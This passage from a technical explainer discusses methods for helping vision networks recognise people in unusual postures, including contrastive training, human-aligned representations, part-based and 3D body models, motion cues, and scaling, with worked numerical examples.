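3. Another part combines the close-up with the whole image and predicts a second label.
4. HDNet averages the two predictions according to that confidence, as CRTNet does.
5. During training, it also compares images of the same scene with a different viewpoint, lighting or materials. It learns to give objects of the same kind similar features despite those changes.

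The last step uses a contrastive loss. For image m in a batch of training images, it is

L_m = −(1/|P|) × Σ ln [exp(z_m · z_p ÷ 0.1) ÷ Σ exp(z_m · z_a ÷ 0.1)]

Here z_m is the list of features for the object in image m, scaled to length 1. The outer sum covers the set P of other images in the batch that show the same kind of object, with features z_p. The inner sum covers all the other images, with features z_a.

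Suppose a chair's features have a similarity of 0.8 to those of another chair, 0.5 to a table's and 0.2 to a bed's. The loss is then about 0.05. If the similarities to the other chair and the table were swapped, it would be about 3.05. Training therefore pushes the two chairs' features together and moves the table's away. The full objective is

L = 0.5 × L_contrast + L_object + L_context + L_final

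The last three terms penalise wrong labels from the close-up, from the combination with the surroundings and from the weighted average.

HDNet correctly named 83% of objects from unseen viewpoints, compared with at most 79% for object-only methods designed to cope with new conditions. Heavily blurring the surroundings in both training and testing lowered its accuracy to 76%, so context accounts for some of its advantage. After training only on rendered rooms, HDNet was correct on 69% of objects in real photographs, compared with 51% for the best method trained without varied views and context.

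Another comparison gives weaker support for context. The paper reports that adding surroundings raised ResNet's score on new viewpoints from 63% to 72%, with both versions trained on four groups of images. But it also reports 63% for ResNet trained on one group, and 73% for ResNet trained on four groups without surroundings. If the 63% in the table is an error, adding surroundings did not help ResNet on new viewpoints.

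These viewpoints differed mainly in vertical angle, so the furniture stayed upright, which is a milder change than a person lying down. Developers could adapt the contrastive step by rendering the same person standing, crouching and lying in the same street, and training the network to give all three similar features. The existing results can't show whether this would work, because HDNet was trained on indoor objects and received the correct boxes.

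### Matching people's judgements of similarity

People tend to group a lizard with other animals, but some networks place it close to plants with similar colours or backgrounds. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) developed AligNet, a method for making networks organise pictures more as people do. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the work's publication in *Nature*.

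The team started with records of people choosing the odd one out of three pictures. It used them to adjust a large "teacher" network, which then judged many new groups of three. Other networks learned to match the teacher's judgements by minimising

Loss = Σ p ln(p ÷ q) + λ × (change in the network's weights)²

For each pair among the three pictures, p is the teacher's probability that the pair is the most alike, and q is the same probability from the learning network. The second term limits changes to what the network has already learned, and λ sets the strength of this term.

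On broad comparisons, such as those between different kinds of animals and objects, the networks agreed with people's majority choice 36% to 57% of the time before training and 66% to 69% of the time afterwards. An individual person agreed with it 62% of the time. Accuracy also improved in 32 of 40 tests that gave the networks one labelled example of each category. On natural photographs chosen because networks often misclassify them, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

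The networks' uncertainty also became a better guide to what people find difficult. On broad comparisons, its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. An adaptive-time network might use this uncertainty to determine when to continue processing, but the team did not test this.

The main experiments don't test unusual poses or the detection of people. The original human judgements covered only one picture of each kind of object, so they don't directly show whether people would group a standing person with a lying one. Developers interested in posture would need to collect judgements on pictures of people in different postures.

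### Bodies as jointed parts

Another proposal is to recognise a body by its parts and how they connect. Ollikka and colleagues note that many of the pictures people found hardest at short viewing times showed an object end-on, which hid its longest axis. They link this to Marr and Nishihara's (1978) proposal to describe three-dimensional shapes by their axes and the arrangement of their parts. By the same reasoning, a person lying with their feet towards the car could be harder to recognise than one lying across its path. However, a few pictures were hard even though the object was rotated only within the plane of the image.

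Deformable part models, an important type of detector around 2010, put a similar idea into practice:

Score = match to whole body + Σ (match to each part − cost of moving that part)

The model penalises a part more the further it is from its expected position, so it tolerates a bent knee but not necessarily a person lying down. If the feet should be 80 pixels below the head but are 80 pixels to one side of it, they are about 113 pixels from their expected position. The filters for individual limbs may also miss limbs that are sideways. To detect people lying down, the model would need a separate arrangement of parts or a way to rotate the whole set.

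Three-dimensional body models handle this more naturally because they describe posture by the angle of each joint and the orientation of the whole body. When somebody lies down with their limbs straight, their orientation changes but their joint angles hardly do. Crouching mainly changes the angles of the hips, knees and ankles. A system could therefore learn about bent knees from standing people and apply this to somebody on the ground.

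Estimating these angles from a photograph is difficult, however, and many programs do it only after a detector has found the person, so they can't recover anyone the detector missed. A detector that relied on a body model's confidence could also miss people in unusual postures, as the filter that Agarwal and colleagues examined seemed to do.

Body models are easier to use for generating training images, because the joint positions are already known. Azer and Flohr did this in BodyBridge, but they found no benefit for ordinary pedestrians and did not test unusual poses.

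### Movement across frames

People can recognise somebody walking from a few moving dots, and video can give a detector similar evidence from motion. The simplest way to use it is to keep tracking a person whose posture changes. If a system has tracked a pedestrian for several seconds and the pedestrian falls, it can treat them as probably still nearby, even when the new posture gets a low detection score. It can also save those frames as training examples if somebody checks the bounding boxes. The San Francisco taxi lost track of the woman it hit, which shows how hard such tracking can be in practice.

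Several weak detections can also add up to strong evidence. In the earlier example of a faint figure on a motorway, the pixels are five times as likely if a person is there, and the starting probability is 0.1%. If frames were independent, five of them would give

Odds = 0.001 × 5^5 ≈ 3.1

That is a probability of about 76%, compared with 0.5% after one frame. But consecutive frames are very similar. If their correlation is 0.5, five frames count as only about 1.7 independent ones after correcting for repeated frames, and the probability rises to only 1.4%. Longer observation would help most if the view, lighting or posture changed.

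The car's movement can reveal a person who is lying still. As the car approaches, nearby points move down the image faster than distant ones, so the top of a body moves down faster than a dark patch of road that started at the same height in the image. For a camera 1.2 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the top of a body 30 centimetres high and 20 metres away appears 45 pixels below the horizon, level with a patch of road 26.7 metres away. After the car moves forward 5 metres, the top of the body is 60 pixels below the horizon and the patch is 55.

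At an initial distance of 40 metres, the same movement produces a difference of less than one pixel, which bumps and camera shake could easily hide. This method also can't tell a person from a torn tyre or a bag of sand. A car may still need to brake for an object of that size, so the system doesn't have to identify it before slowing down.

### From naming objects to finding people

A network can be good at naming objects and still be a poor detector, because a street image contains far more background than people. If the second stage of a detector receives 300 candidate boxes per image and mistakes 1% of the background boxes for people, it produces about three false alarms per image. To reach 0.1 false positives per image, it can mistake only about one background box in 3,000. Tests that supply the correct box, as HDNet's did, don't measure how often a network mistakes background for people.

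The improvement in object detection reported by Geirhos and colleagues is therefore more relevant than a gain in naming objects, but it covered many kinds of object and did not isolate people in unusual postures. A 2024 study by Sundaram and colleagues, also cited in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, found that networks trained to match human similarity judgements became better at counting objects and marking their outlines. Those tasks, like detection, require a network to separate objects from their surroundings, but they do not test pedestrian detection.

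### Whether scale could do the same job

More data and larger networks may bring the same improvements without imitating human vision. In the tests by Abbas and Deny, architecture and training objective made little difference to performance on unusual poses, while very large datasets helped substantially. Network size also mattered. Of two EfficientNet versions trained on the same 300 million extra images, the one with 480 million parameters beat every other network, while the one with 66 million did about as well as many networks trained on much less data.

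Gemini's near-human score on rotated objects supports this argument, though its training data are unknown. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) concludes that the internal features of large vision models can be used to tell a rotated object from its mirror image. Such models may therefore keep information about pose without a special operator like Dinh and Deny's.

An accurate network can still make different errors from people. Abbas and Deny's best network mistook a cannon turned by 90 degrees for a harp or guillotine, and often called a bicycle a unicycle. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that enlarging ImageNet networks improved their accuracy but did not consistently bring their similarity judgements closer to people's. In the later study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people less often than the networks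 trained with AligNet did. AligNet starts with large pretrained networks, so developers can use both scale and human judgements.

Unusual errors are not always a disadvantage. If a driver and a warning system each miss a share p of people, and their error consistency is κ, then

Share missed by both = p² + κ × p × (1 − p)

If a driver and a warning system each miss 10% of pedestrians, both will miss the same person 1% of the time if their errors are independent, 4.6% if κ (the agreement between their errors beyond chance) is 0.4, and 10% if they always miss the same people. A warning system is therefore more useful if its weaknesses differ from the driver's than if it is equally accurate but shares them. A driverless car has no attentive driver to catch its errors, and engineers can't rely on their own eyesight to predict which pedestrians it will miss.
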